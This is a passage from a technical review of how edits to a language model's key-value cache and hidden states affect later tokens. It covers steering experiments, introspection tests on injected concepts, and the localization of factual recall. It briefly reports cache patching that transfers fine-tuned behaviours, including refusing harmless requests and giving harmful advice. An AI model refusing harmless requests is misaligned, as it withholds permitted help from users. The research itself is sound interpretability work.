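Llama's best score was 2.47, at α = 1.5. Putting the code examples in the prompt as text worked better, with scores of 3.67 for Qwen and 3.80 for Llama.

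An edit that produces valid output may still interfere with other information in the cache. In another test on Qwen3-8B, Pustovit stored facts in a cache and added a value difference for formal style. Up to α = 0.7, the model answered 72–73% of questions correctly, the same as without steering. At α = 2.0, it answered 40.5% correctly.

The effect also depends on which layers' values are changed. Changing the values in only the middle third of the layers gave the full effect on Qwen and 92% of the full score on Llama. Changing them in only the last third had almost no effect on either model, although generated tokens could still attend to those values.

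The softmax may be a second reason why key arithmetic failed. An error in a value reaches a later token scaled down by the attention weight. An error in a key changes the attention score, which the softmax exponentiates, and if the error raises that position's weight, every other position loses weight. Pustovit changed the whole cached prefix, so such errors could occur at hundreds of positions.

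Editing keys can work, though. Belitsky and colleagues successfully steered models by editing both keys and values in the cache. They edited only one position, which makes conflicts between rotated vectors much less likely. However, *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) cites a study of caches shared between two versions of a model, in which reused values mattered more than reused keys.

### When the key decides the answer

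In other cases the key matters far more than the value. For example, when Cheng, Xu and colleagues tested the "Anna Oslo" lookup, restoring the key at "Oslo" repaired almost all of the damage. Restoring the value recovered only about 2% of the lost margin, and restoring the later token's query recovered less than 1%.

The researchers examined this more closely in small models of about 150,000 parameters. One task resembles a text with "Anna chose Oslo" and "Ben chose Rome". Both cities follow the same word, so the model has to use the name further back to tell them apart. When the researchers blocked the connection that brings the name to the answer's position, accuracy fell from 100% to about 50%, which is chance between two candidates. Restoring the original key at the correct answer's position brought accuracy back to 100%, while restoring the value there left it at about 50%.

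An edited key can also interfere with retrieving an answer stored at another position. Cheng, Xu and colleagues trained a model to find the colour paired with an adjective, then adapted it to treat adjectives of similar meaning as matches. They gave it 16 adjective-colour pairs and asked for the colour paired with one exact adjective. When the other 15 adjectives were all similar in meaning but were paired with a different colour, accuracy was 20.8%.

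The researchers then replaced the keys of those 15 pairs with keys from unrelated adjectives, and accuracy rose to 100%. Replacing the values instead left it at 21.0%. Conversely, putting the similar adjectives' keys into a prompt with unrelated adjectives cut accuracy from 100% to 21.1%, while putting in their values did not lower it.

The correct pair's key and value did not change, so the other keys must have drawn attention away from it. This experiment changed 15 positions at once, but even one competitor can cause errors. Accuracy was 79.8% in a prompt of the same length with only one similar adjective.

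A new key affects a later token only if that token's query matches it. Before the adaptation, the model chose the right colour for a similar adjective 36.1% of the time, and afterwards it did so 100% of the time. Copying only the adapted keys into the original model gave 50.6%, copying only the adapted query gave 62.0%, and copying both gave 100%. Copying the values made no difference. An edit may therefore strongly affect one later token and barely affect the next because their queries differ.

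### One edited token in place of a prompt token

Adding an instruction to a prompt also gives later tokens new keys and values to use. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu work out when an edit to one existing token can have exactly the same effect on an attention head as one extra prompt token.

They compare the two for one head in one layer. The later token has the same hidden state in both cases, and the context states are the ones computed before any intervention. Let t be the last token of the input and p the added prompt token. Before the softmax divides by the total, their weights are

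A_t = exp(q · k_t / √d) and A_p = exp(q · k_p / √d)

The edited token has to replace both. It does so if its new weight and new value satisfy

A_t' = A_t + A_p and v_t' = (A_t v_t + A_p v_p) / (A_t + A_p)

Suppose A_t = 3, A_p = 1 and the other positions add up to 16. With the prompt token present, the two tokens together receive 4/20, or 20%, of the attention. To match this, the edit must raise A_t from 3 to 4, a score shift of ln(4/3) = 0.288. It must also move the value a quarter of the way from v_t to v_p.

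Adding a quarter of the difference h_p − h_t to the hidden state gives the right value, because the value is linear in the state. It also shifts the score by, say, 0.10. The remaining 0.188 has to come from adding a direction z that W_V maps to zero but that changes this query's score. Zhu and Zhu prove that an exact match is possible whenever such a direction exists. This condition is easy to meet in a large model, because a head's W_V maps most directions to zero.

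The edit was built for one query, but each later token has its own. The match remains exact as long as the later query differs from the original only in directions perpendicular to both the key difference k_p − k_t and the edit's key change r W_K. Changes perpendicular to k_p − k_t preserve the ratio of A_p to A_t, so the blended value is still right. If they are also perpendicular to r W_K, the edit multiplies the token's weight by the same factor as before. With keys of length 128, the query can change in at least 126 dimensions without affecting the match.

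Movement along the other two can break the match. Suppose a later query raises the score of p by 1 relative to t but leaves the edit's effect on the score unchanged. The ratio A_p/A_t rises from 0.333 to 0.906. In the prompted run, the prompt token then supplies 48% of the pair's combined value, but the edited token's value still contains only 25% of v_p. To match the pair's total weight, the edit would have to multiply the weight of t by 1.906, but it still multiplies it by 1.333. The mismatch arises because a separate prompt token can gain attention on its own, while the edited token holds the old and new content in a fixed blend.

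Zhu and Zhu also bound the error. Let ρ be the distance from the new query to the nearest one that preserves the match, and D the largest distance between any two of the original values. Then

error ≤ D (2‖k_p − k_t‖ + ‖r W_K‖) ρ / (4√d)

and the error never exceeds D. With d = 128, a key difference of length 4 and a key change of length 3, the error is at most 24% of D for each unit of distance.

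The same method works for several prompt tokens and several edited ones, all changed by the same vector. Each additional token can add another key difference, which is another direction in which the query must not change. With four prompt tokens and four edited tokens, there can be eight such directions instead of two, so editing more positions can make the match less robust.

Zhu and Zhu tested these predictions on 100 examples in OLMo 3 7B, using the model's real attention computation, which includes the normalization and rotary encoding that their theory leaves out. In one test, they fitted an edit to imitate four prompt tokens for one query, then changed the query. The error was very small when the new query stayed in the predicted safe set, and it grew with distance from that set. Errors also tended to grow with the number of prompt tokens and the number of edited tokens.

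Several heads use the same edited state, which makes an exact match harder. Zhu and Zhu construct a case with two heads in which each could be matched separately but no single edit matches both. The steered token's state has two numbers, x and y. One head uses x as the value and y for the match score, and the other does the reverse, so their outputs are

x e^y / (1 + e^y) and y e^x / (1 + e^x)

The prompt token would make both outputs −0.424. Making x more negative lowers the first head's output, but it also reduces the second head's attention to the token. Any solution would need x = y, but then the outputs never fall below about −0.28. In other cases the heads' errors can cancel when the output matrix combines them, so the layer's total may be right even though each head's output is wrong.

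The theorem also covers only one layer. An edit changes the states that higher layers use, including their queries, but the proof holds all of these fixed. It also takes the generated text as given. An edit that imitates a prompt token perfectly in one head may therefore still lead to a different answer, and Zhu and Zhu don't claim that the two methods are equivalent for a whole model. The edit they construct depends on the prompt and query, but it points partly in the same direction as an ordinary steering vector. The cosine similarity between the two was positive at every layer they evaluated in OLMo 3 7B.

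### One strong edit in place of many weak ones

If an experimenter steers many positions weakly, a stronger edit at one of them can sometimes do the same job. Zhu and Zhu compare adding λr at every position in a set S with adding βr at a single position j in that set. If attention weights stay at their original values, the two give a later token the same added content when

β* = λ × (total weight on S) / (weight on j)

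With five positions of equal weight and λ = 0.1, β* is 0.5. If two positions have weights in the ratio 1 to 3, β* for a single edit that replaces both is 4λ at the first position but only 1.33λ at the second, so the choice of position can matter more than the number of positions replaced.

The rule is exact only if r doesn't change the match scores. Suppose each of the five positions has a weight of 0.05, and adding r to a position would raise its score by 0.4. If the weights stayed fixed, adding 0.1r at all five positions or 0.5r at one would deliver 2.5% of r W_V. With the score changes included, the five weak edits raise their combined weight from 0.25 to 0.258 and deliver 2.6%. The single strong edit raises its position's weight from 0.05 to 0.060 and delivers 3.0%. It overshoots more because its score shift is five times as large.

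Zhu and Zhu tested the rule in OLMo 3 7B by comparing weak steering at 128 positions with a single edit at various strengths. Over 100 examples, the single edit whose head outputs were closest to those of steering all 128 positions had, on average, the predicted strength β*. If all 128 positions had equal weight, β* would be 12.8 for λ = 0.1. After normalization, an edit that large can leave little of the position's original content, so it may lose information that the weak edits would have preserved.

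A close match in one layer also doesn't mean that β* is the best strength for controlling the model's behaviour. Steering at every token keeps changing the states from which later tokens compute their queries, keys and values, but the rule holds those states fixed. Zhu and Zhu therefore chose the strengths for their behavioural experiments by trying several and measuring the results.

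## Carried by the cache or by the generated text

An edit often changes the generated text, which Zhu and Zhu treat as given. Suppose an edit at the Colosseum's name leads the model to mention the Seine early in its description, and forty tokens later the model writes "Paris". Its attention heads may have drawn on the edited keys and values. Or the edit may have affected the later token only through the word "Seine", in which case an unedited model given the same text would also have written "Paris".

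An edit can affect later tokens through altered keys and values while the text stays the same (the cache route), or through the different words it made the model write (the text route). Both routes use the cache, but only the text route's entries can be reproduced from the text alone. Recomputing the cache from the text without the edit restores the entries for the generated word "Seine", but not the edited entries at the Colosseum's name.

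### Keeping the words and swapping the cache

To separate the routes, an experimenter keeps the tokens the same, swaps the cache and measures the margin again. The full design pairs each of two texts with each of two caches. The numbers below are invented for the Colosseum example and give the margin log P(Paris) − log P(Rome) in nats.

| | Cache built without the edit | Cache built with the edit |
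|---|---|---|
| Text written without the edit | −6.0 | −4.5 |
| Text written with the edit | −2.0 | +0.5 |

The top-left cell is an ordinary run without the edit, and the bottom-right cell is an ordinary run with it. For the bottom-left cell, the experimenter has the model reprocess, without the edit, the text it wrote under the edit. For the top-right cell, the experimenter applies the edit while the model processes the text it wrote without the edit.

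With the unedited cache, changing the text raises the margin by 4.0 nats, which is the effect of the text route. Switching to the edited cache while keeping the new text adds another 2.5 nats, for a total effect of 6.5 nats. With the original text, however, the edited cache adds only 1.5 nats. The effect of the cache route in this example therefore depends on the text, and is larger when the text also mentions the Seine.

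If the edit doesn't change any words, the two rows are identical and the whole effect belongs to the cache route.

The swap also has to cover every position the edit has affected. Restoring only the entries at the Colosseum's name would leave the edit's effects in the entries of later tokens that had already attended to the name. Recomputing the whole cache from the text removes those effects too.

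Even without an edit, cached states can hold information that the remaining text lacks. In *Thinking Outside the Box*, DeLise and Cromelin (2026) gave five models a text with a secret code near the start, followed by filler and a question about the code. The cache kept only the newest 512 positions, so the code's own entry eventually dropped out. When they recomputed the last 512 tokens from scratch, with the code just outside them, the models averaged 24.4%, where chance was 25% because they scored four candidate codes.

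The models were much more accurate when they kept the original cache. On the first step without the code's own cache entry, accuracy was 32% and 47% for two small Qwen models, 82% for Llama 3.1 8B, 97% for Mistral 7B and 100% for Muse Glimmer 30B. Later positions had stored the code in their own keys and values while they could still attend to it.

This was an easy case, because every token of the question except the last could still attend to the code directly. In a variant with a longer introduction, DeLise and Cromelin moved the code far enough back that the last nine tokens could not attend to it directly. Muse Glimmer still scored 96% and Mistral 89%, but Llama fell to 56% and both Qwen models to about chance. Models evidently differ in how well they pass information through the cache, even when the architecture allows it.

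### One neuron and the second digit

The edit that changed Qwen3-4B's answer from 17 to 15 shows the cache route at a single position. Huang and Liu raised the activation of one neuron in the MLP of layer 29 (they number the model's 36 layers from 0) from −9.86 to about −8.04, and removed the edit before the model processed the first digit of the answer. That digit was 1 with or without the edit, so the fall in the margin of 7 over 5, from +0.390 to −0.030 nats, came entirely through the cache.

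The upward-only rule meant that the edit could change cached entries only in layers 30 to 35. Huang and Liu checked the saved caches and found no changes in lower layers or at earlier positions. Everything the edit passed on to the second digit was therefore in the keys and values of those six layers at one position.

The architecture guarantees that swapping all of these entries reproduces the other run exactly, so that test mainly confirms that the code works. As a further check, Huang and Liu replaced entries with copies of themselves and swapped the entries one position earlier, and neither changed anything. To find out which entries mattered most, they then swapped the entries two layers at a time.

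Layers 32 and 33 carried the largest share of the change in the margin, about 68%. Copying their edited entries into the unedited run lowered the margin from +0.390 to +0.104, and the answer stayed at 17. Copying their unedited entries into the edited run raised it from −0.030 to +0.257, and the answer returned to 17. The two swaps moved the margin by almost the same amount, 0.285 and 0.287 nats, but only the second changed the answer, because the edited run was 0.030 nats from a tie.

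The other two pairs of layers, 30–31 and 34–35, contributed less, but either was also enough to restore 17. No single pair produced 15 in the unedited run. From the answers alone, each pair would seem able to undo the edit but not to cause it.

Within layers 32 and 33, swapping only the values produced about 54% of the full change in the margin, and swapping only the keys produced about 14%. These shares don't cleanly separate the effect of new content from the effect of changed attention weights, because a changed value in layer 32 can alter the next token's query in layer 33, and therefore its attention weights.

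Huang and Liu next looked for the attention heads that used the edited values while the model processed the digit 1. They made a hybrid run that kept the edit but used unedited values in layers 32 and 33. They then copied the output of head 26 in layer 33 from the hybrid run into the edited run. This raised the margin by 0.153 nats and restored 17. The effect was about 82% as large as that of copying the outputs of all 32 heads in that layer, and 36% as large as that of the original edit.

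Copying the other 31 heads' outputs also restored 17, although it raised the margin by only 0.034 nats, so head 26 was not the only route. As a control, the researchers copied head 0's output, which had almost no effect. This is weak evidence that head 26 is special, because head 0's output had changed only 4.4% as much as head 26's.

### Why equal changes had unequal effects

Replacing head 26 had 4.5 times as much effect on the margin as replacing the other 31 heads together. This is surprising, because the two replacements changed the attention block's output by almost the same amount (the changes had lengths of 1.739 and 1.733). If no later layer had responded to these changes, they would have raised the margin by about 0.022 and 0.023 nats.

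The difference arose in the MLPs of the last two layers. Huang and Liu repeated both replacements while holding those MLPs' outputs at their values from the edited run. The next table gives the increases in the margin, in nats. The researchers used saved states to calculate the rows in which one MLP is held fixed, without generating new answers.

| MLP outputs held fixed | Replacing head 26 | Replacing the other 31 heads |
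|---|---|---|
| Neither | +0.153 | +0.034 |
| Layer 34 only | +0.088 | +0.062 |
| Layer 35 only | +0.069 | +0.010 |
| Both | +0.033 | +0.031 |

Holding both MLPs fixed reduced the gap between the two replacements from 0.119 to 0.0025 nats, because the MLPs had amplified one change far more than the other. The MLPs also interacted. Holding layer 34 fixed weakened head 26's effect but strengthened that of the other heads. A head's effect on the answer therefore also depends on how later layers process its output.

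### How much the switched answer shows

Huang and Liu edited the model on eighteen prompts asking for a number from 1 to 30, and chose this prompt because the answer switched. 17 and 15 were almost tied on it, with a gap of 0.39 nats between them, compared with 3.0 to 22.9 nats on the other seventeen.

They then repeated the edit on a new prompt, at 5% higher strength. They also tried twelve further wordings at the original strength, but only one met their conditions for the test, which included an unedited answer of 17. Eight of the others led to a different number, and three to no number within 80 tokens. The table compares the three prompts on which they measured the edit's effect on the second digit.

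| Prompt | Margin of 7 over 5 before | Change | Margin after | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen near a tie | +0.390 | −0.420 | −0.030 | 17 → 15 |
| Held-out prompt | +10.931 | −0.360 | +10.571 | 17 |
| Later wording | +5.853 | −0.416 | +5.437 | 17 |

The cached change moved the margin by a similar amount on all three prompts, but it switched the answer only where the starting margin was close to zero. Huang and Liu caution that the prompts also differed in wording and in the text the model wrote before the number, so the starting margin may not be the only reason the outcomes differed.

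The role of the late MLPs was less consistent. On the later wording, holding them fixed again removed most of the gap between head 26 and the other heads. On the held-out prompt, it reversed the gap, leaving the other heads with slightly more effect than head 26.

Editing the same neuron also lowered the log-odds of a leading 2 against a leading 1 by a median of 0.65 nats across the eighteen prompts. If those two digits had been nearly tied, the edit could have changed the first digit from 2 to 1, and it would then have affected the second digit through both the cache and the generated text.

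### Both routes in one experiment

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, measured the two routes over a much longer text. Their prompts place the model in one of two zones with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, and ask for a few sentences about being there. Each zone comes up six times. The prompt ends by asking which zone the model would continue in.

During the turns about one zone, the experimenters added a steering vector to the hidden states after the model's middle layer. They built the vector by contrasting passages about pleasant and unpleasant experiences, and added it with a positive or negative sign. They did not steer the other zone's turns, and they turned steering off before the final question. Their margin is the log-probability of the steered zone's name minus that of the other zone's name.

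This procedure edits far more than one position. The six steered replies alone can contain 420 tokens, and the experimenters also steered the instructions before them. The results therefore show what the cache can carry, but not how much a single position can carry.

With positive steering, OLMo-2-32B wrote descriptions of birdsong and a nearby brook, and with negative steering it described silence and dread. To measure the text route, Berg and Kaiser processed each finished conversation again without steering. Over 300 conversations, the margin still rose as the original steering became more positive, so the words alone were enough to shift the choice. The margin generally rose more steeply with the original cache in place, and that extra effect came through the cache route.

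The model wrote its text under steering in this comparison, which therefore uses the bottom row of the two-by-two table. The cache might have had an extra effect only because the cheerful or gloomy words agreed with it. To test this, Berg and Kaiser ran a second version for the top row, in which the model wrote all twelve descriptions without steering and they applied the vector only while it processed the finished text. The margin again rose with the steering strength, by about as much as before.

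In one of these conversations, the margin in favour of Zone W6 was 1.78 nats with the ordinary cache and 3.53 with the steered one. The model chose W6 both times, but the steered cache raised the odds of W6 by a factor of 5.8. The unsteered margin was already positive, perhaps because the model had described W6 as cosy and the other zone as sterile. Comparing two caches for the same conversation controls for such differences in description.

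Comparing the fixed-text version with the original also tests whether the effects of the two routes add independently. When Berg and Kaiser ran both versions with the same code, the estimates of the cache effect differed detectably in three of seven models, by 11–16%. For this task, the two effects are close to additive.

### What the cached change did

Berg and Kaiser asked which zone the model would avoid, to test whether steering had simply made the steered zone's name more prominent in the cache, so that the model would give it as the answer to any question. The effect reversed in every model where they had found one: positive steering made the steered zone's name a less likely answer. A general tendency to repeat that name would have raised its probability under both questions.

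They also took text written under steering of one sign and had the model process it under steering of the opposite sign. This could reverse the model's choice, so that it named the other zone even though the text described the steered zone more positively.

The effect depended on the vector's direction as well as its size. In OLMo-2-32B, 24 random vectors of the same length had much smaller effects, centred near zero. In the five models with a clear result (OLMo-2-32B, Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-14B, Mistral-Small-24B and Llama-3.1-8B), vectors for contrasts such as indoor and outdoor also had smaller effects than the pleasantness vector. The effect was not robust in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B.

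The cached change still had an effect without a description in the earlier text. When Berg and Kaiser replaced the passages with a bare statement of which zone the model was in and an empty reply, the effect remained positive in all seven models and exceeded that of every random vector in all but Gemma. Steering also generally didn't erase the words stored at the same positions. As steering became stronger, five models could still repeat an earlier passage word for word about as well as before, while Gemma and Mistral got worse at it.

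Steering one turn per zone was enough to produce a positive effect in every model, though in Qwen3-32B and Gemma the effect was no larger than the strongest random effect. Steering more turns generally increased the effect. With the total strength held constant, steering one turn at full strength usually had more effect than steering six turns at a sixth of the strength. Under the attention formula, this can happen when the edit also raises the attention weight on its position, but Berg and Kaiser did not test whether that was the cause.

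They tested keys and values separately in three models by combining the keys from one cache with the values from the other. The keys accounted for most of the effect in Llama-3.1-8B and the values for most of it in Qwen3-14B, while both contributed in OLMo-2-32B. Huang and Liu's finding that values carry a larger share of the effect therefore doesn't hold in general, even for edits that act entirely through the cache.

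### The same cache with different weights

Whether a cached change affects the answer also depends on how the model was trained to use it. Berg and Kaiser ran the same conversations through four versions of OLMo-2-32B from successive stages of training, adding the same vector at the same positions. The cache effect was small in the base model and in the version trained on example answers. It grew mainly in the next stage, direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

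The vector for pleasantness barely changed over these stages. When Berg and Kaiser built it separately for each version, the cosine similarities were all above 0.995. So the base model already had much the same direction in its hidden states but made little use of it when choosing a zone.

*KV-Cache Patching* swaps caches between a model fine-tuned for a particular behaviour and its unmodified base model. It tests, for twelve behaviours in three models of up to 8 billion parameters, whether the fine-tuned model's cache is sufficient to produce the behaviour in the base model and necessary for the behaviour in the fine-tuned model.

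Answering in German and refusing harmless requests passed both tests. Each behaviour moved with the cache and disappeared without it. New skills, such as turning Hungarian spelling into phonetic symbols, stayed mostly with the fine-tuned weights. The researchers suggest that the cache can activate behaviour that the base model can already produce. A cached change in favour of "Paris" could work similarly, since an unedited model can already write about Paris.

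In these swaps, including the last prompt token substantially changed the results for tendencies such as giving harmful advice. Large shifts also occurred at a few earlier tokens in the system prompt and chat format. These tokens were identical in every training example, so fine-tuning may have taught the model to store the behaviour there.

### Asking the model about the edit

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) asked a model about an edit carried by the cache. They steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct towards a concept, such as bread or fear, by adding the concept's vector in layers 21 to 42 of 64 while the model processed a first message and a fixed reply. They then stopped adding the vector, sent a second message asking whether the model detected an injected thought, and measured the probability of "yes".

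The words were the same with and without the edit, and no steering was active during the question. Any effect on the answer therefore had to come through the cached states of the first exchange.

With a short explanation of the experiment, the edit raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. The researchers then added a document to the first message, explaining how cached states carry information forward and summarizing earlier evidence that models can detect such edits. With the document, the edit raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%. The document also lengthened the edited part of the prompt, but filler text of the same length had only a minor effect.

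The wording of the question also affected accuracy. When the researchers asked more vaguely whether some concept seemed particularly salient, accuracy was 68% without a document and as high as 84% with the filler. These figures average the rates of correct "yes" and correct "no" answers, so chance is 50%. The document that had helped Qwen reduced Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75% to 38%, mostly because Llama answered "yes" even when there had been no edit.

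A general push towards "yes" explains only part of these results. On questions with obvious answers, such as whether the Earth is a planet, the edit changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points. Random vectors of the same length raised it by an average of 0.24 points on the questions about injection, while concept vectors raised it by 21.1. But on factual questions that the model often got wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the edit shifted the answer by up to 25.8 points. In several conditions, the shift on these factual questions was larger than on the question about injection.

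A second test gives better evidence that the cache carried the particular concept. The researchers gave the model a numbered list of nine concepts in random order and asked for the number of the injected one. Because the order was random and steering was off, a leftover tendency to write "programming" would not produce the right number. They read the answer from the hidden state at layer 62, near the top of the model, where the signal was strongest.

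In the best condition, these readings provided 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about which of the nine concepts the researchers had injected. When the injected concept was programming, the readings indicated it 99.9% of the time, but they were never correct for cats or bread. The signal weakened in the last layers, so the model's written answers would have revealed less.

### Persistence and access

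Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, agree that the effects of steering persist in the cache, but object that this does not show that a model can recognize the edit as an edit. The steered states may resemble those the model would compute from a text about programming. A later attention head could match them with the word "programming" in the list, as it would after an ordinary mention of the subject. The model could then give the right number without representing that anyone had changed its states.

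Lederman and Mahowald steered Qwen3-235B with vectors for 821 concepts and compared stopping at the end of the prompt with continuing during the answer. The model reported an injected thought about equally often in both cases. When the vector was added in layers 50 to 90, however, the model mentioned the right concept much less often if steering stopped at the end of the prompt. In layers 20 to 40, stopping there made no significant difference.

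For the higher layers, then, many correct names depended on the continuing edit, which directly pushed each new token towards the concept. This may be partly because fewer layers above can use a change cached there.

With steering active throughout, 75% of the wrong concepts Qwen named were "apple", regardless of which concept the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model can detect that something is unusual without reliably identifying what it is.

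Even the "yes" answers need controls. At many layers, Qwen3-235B answered "yes" as often when asked whether another model had received an injected thought as when asked about itself. At layer 30 and the highest strength, it also answered "yes" 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Lederman and Mahowald still count the main effect as real because, in the layers they rely on, the model answered "yes" more often to the actual question than to any of these controls.

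Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept the objection in a revised version of their paper. They now describe their result as an injected concept that persists and that later processing can use to answer a question. Two of their findings support this more modest claim. Yes-or-no detection was at chance in the condition where the concept was easiest to identify. Detection was also about as good when they wrongly told the model that they had fine-tuned its weights as when they correctly described the edit to its activations.

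The modest reading is enough to establish the cache route, because a later answer only has to depend on the cached change. To show that it has access to the edit as an edit, a model would have to distinguish the edit from ordinary text that produces a similar state. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did not test this, but they cite a study by Singh and colleagues in which models could not reliably distinguish edits to their activations from matched changes to the input.

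## Edits at a subject token and the layer by which they must arrive

Much of the research on which positions later tokens draw information from uses short factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". This research points to the last token of the subject's name in particular.

The causal mask helps explain why. When the model processes "Eiffel", the text could still be about the engineer Gustave Eiffel. "Tower" is the first position that can attend to the whole name, but it can't attend to "is in the city of", which comes later. So at this position the model has to gather facts about the tower before it has any information about which fact will be relevant.

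### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, found this position by damaging a prompt and repairing one hidden state at a time. They called the method causal tracing. It takes three runs on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal, and the experimenters save every hidden state. In the second, they add random noise to the embeddings of the name, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings themselves, so that the model usually loses the answer. The third run has the same noise, but at one position and layer they put back the saved state. They then compare the probability of "Seattle" across the runs:

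total effect = P(normal) − P(noisy)

indirect effect = P(noisy, one state restored) − P(noisy)

Across 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer 15 state at the last token of the name recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. States near the top of the model at the last prompt token also had large effects, as expected, because the model computes its prediction there.

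At the name, the MLPs mattered more than attention. Restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues then restored a state at the name while keeping the later MLP outputs there at their noisy values. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. A low-layer state at "Needle" thus affects the prediction mainly through the MLPs above it, whose outputs are already part of the state by the higher layers.

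### From the name to the answer

Causal tracing identifies states that can restore an answer, but it doesn't show when the information leaves them. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied when this happens in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, using attention knockout. In chosen layers, they set the attention scores between two positions to minus infinity, as the causal mask does for later tokens, so that one position could not draw on the other. They tested GPT-2 XL and the 28-layer GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts it had answered correctly.

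Blocking the last prompt token's attention to the subject's name in the middle-to-upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words reduced the probability by 35–45%, with the largest effect in lower layers. The last token therefore seems to receive information about the question before it receives the fact about the subject.

To see what information the name's last token held by then, Geva and colleagues converted its hidden state into scores for vocabulary tokens and looked at the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man", at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, these included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the top tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Removing the outputs of ten early MLPs at that position cut this share by about 88%, while removing attention outputs cut it by less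 than 30%.

The answer usually ranked far down the list, at about 1,000 on average. An attention head then moved it to the top. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, the model's answer was the top word in at least one attention block's output to the last token, converted in the same way. Blocking attention to the name reduced this share to 30.2%.

These findings suggest that a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" in three stages. In the early layers, MLPs at "Tower" add facts about the monument, including its city, to the state there. Meanwhile, the state at the final "of" takes in information from earlier words that a city should come next. Heads in the middle and upper layers then match the query at "of" with the key at "Tower", and their value and output matrices extract "Paris" from the state at "Tower".

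Geva and colleagues acknowledge that their knockouts don't block every indirect path. If they block direct attention from "of" to "Tower" in some layers, information from "Tower" can still reach "of" through "is" or "city", which may have received it in earlier layers. They blocked attention across several adjacent layers at once (nine in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J), which reduces this leakage but doesn't rule it out.

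### Writing a new fact into the name

If later tokens take facts about a subject from its last token, an experimenter should be able to write a new fact there. Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023), in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, did this with a method named REMEDI, which changes one hidden state in one layer:

h' = h + W h_attr + b

Here h_attr is the model's average hidden state over the words of the new fact, such as "plays the oboe". The matrix W and the vector b are the same for every fact, and training sets them so that the edited model gives a suitable continuation. For "John went to work at", this might be "the concert hall", which uses the fact without repeating it. The training also penalizes changes to the model's predictions for the words between the name and the answer.

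In one test, GPT-J had to choose a person's occupation from 28 options. Given a sentence from the person's biography, it was right 55% of the time. Adding the same information to the hidden state of the last token of the person's name in layer 12 raised its accuracy to 71%. With no biography in the prompt, the edit raised accuracy from 5% to 66%, so one edited position could largely replace the sentence.

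For well-known subjects, Hernandez and colleagues made the edit in layer 1. The new answer became more probable than the old one in 98.2% of cases, compared with 80.2% when they stated the new fact in the prompt. This measure is lenient because a third answer could still be the most likely. The edit also changed more than the chosen fact. After an edit to make the mathematician Leonhard Euler an opera composer, GPT-J wrote that he was born in Venice. Descriptions of the subjects also resembled the original text less after the edit than when the new fact was in the prompt.

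### The deadline

Under the reach rules, an edit at "Tower" could affect the answer even if made just before the last layer. In practice, it usually has to be made earlier, because the heads that look up the city sit in a limited range of layers. An edit above that range changes keys and values that few heads will use to look up the city, and by then the state at "of" already includes "Paris".

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied questions where timing matters even more, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to get from "Imagine" to John Lennon, then to Yoko Ono. To find out when it had identified Lennon, they copied the hidden state at "Imagine" into a separate prompt that led the model to describe what the state represented. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the intermediate person first appeared at layer 7.7 on average,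 and the final answer first appeared at the last prompt token at layer 16.9. These averages include only correctly answered questions where the method found the person or answer.

They also looked for the layer at which information first showed signs of moving from the end of the first step to the last prompt token. For correct answers in six models, this layer was on average between 31% and 40% of the way up. An edit at "Imagine" in the upper half of such a model would therefore often come after the transfer had begun.

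Biran and colleagues then tested questions that the models got wrong even though they could answer both steps separately. They copied a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position, then ran the model from there. This back-patching gives the model a second pass through some of its layers. The table shows how many of the wrong answers were corrected by back-patching between at least one pair of layers.

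| Model | Failures tested | Repaired at the end of the first step | Repaired at the last prompt token |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 351 | 41.0% | 42.5% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 413 | 32.4% | 36.1% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 371 | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 595 | 57.3% | 57.8% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 202 | 66.3% | 56.4% |
| Pythia 12B | 372 | 63.2% | 61.8% |

These rates assume someone picks the best pair of layers for each question after seeing the results. A 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs, so some repairs may be due to chance. Biran and colleagues describe back-patching as a method of analysis and say it isn't yet a practical way to answer questions.

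The evidence that failures come from a slow first step is also mixed. In four of the six models, the person in the middle first appeared 0.2 to 3 layers later in failed questions than in correct ones. In the other two, the person appeared slightly earlier.

When Biran and colleagues back-patched the end of the first step in LLaMA 2 13B, the repairs came mostly from states in the lower layers, and writing into the upper layers never worked. This fits the idea of a deadline, but the test is weak in the upper layers because the source layer has to be above the target. A patch into a high layer can only bring in a state from slightly higher up, which may differ little from the one it replaces.

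### What held in newer models

The same two sites appear in later models. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) reports both in every language model it tested, one in the early layers at the subject and one in the middle-to-late layers at the last token. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found them in all four models it traced, including Qwen and Dream. Dream is a diffusion model, which fills in masked words and lets tokens attend in both directions. The causal mask therefore can't fully explain why the last token of the name matters in this model, although Dream may have inherited the pattern from Qwen, whose weights it started from.

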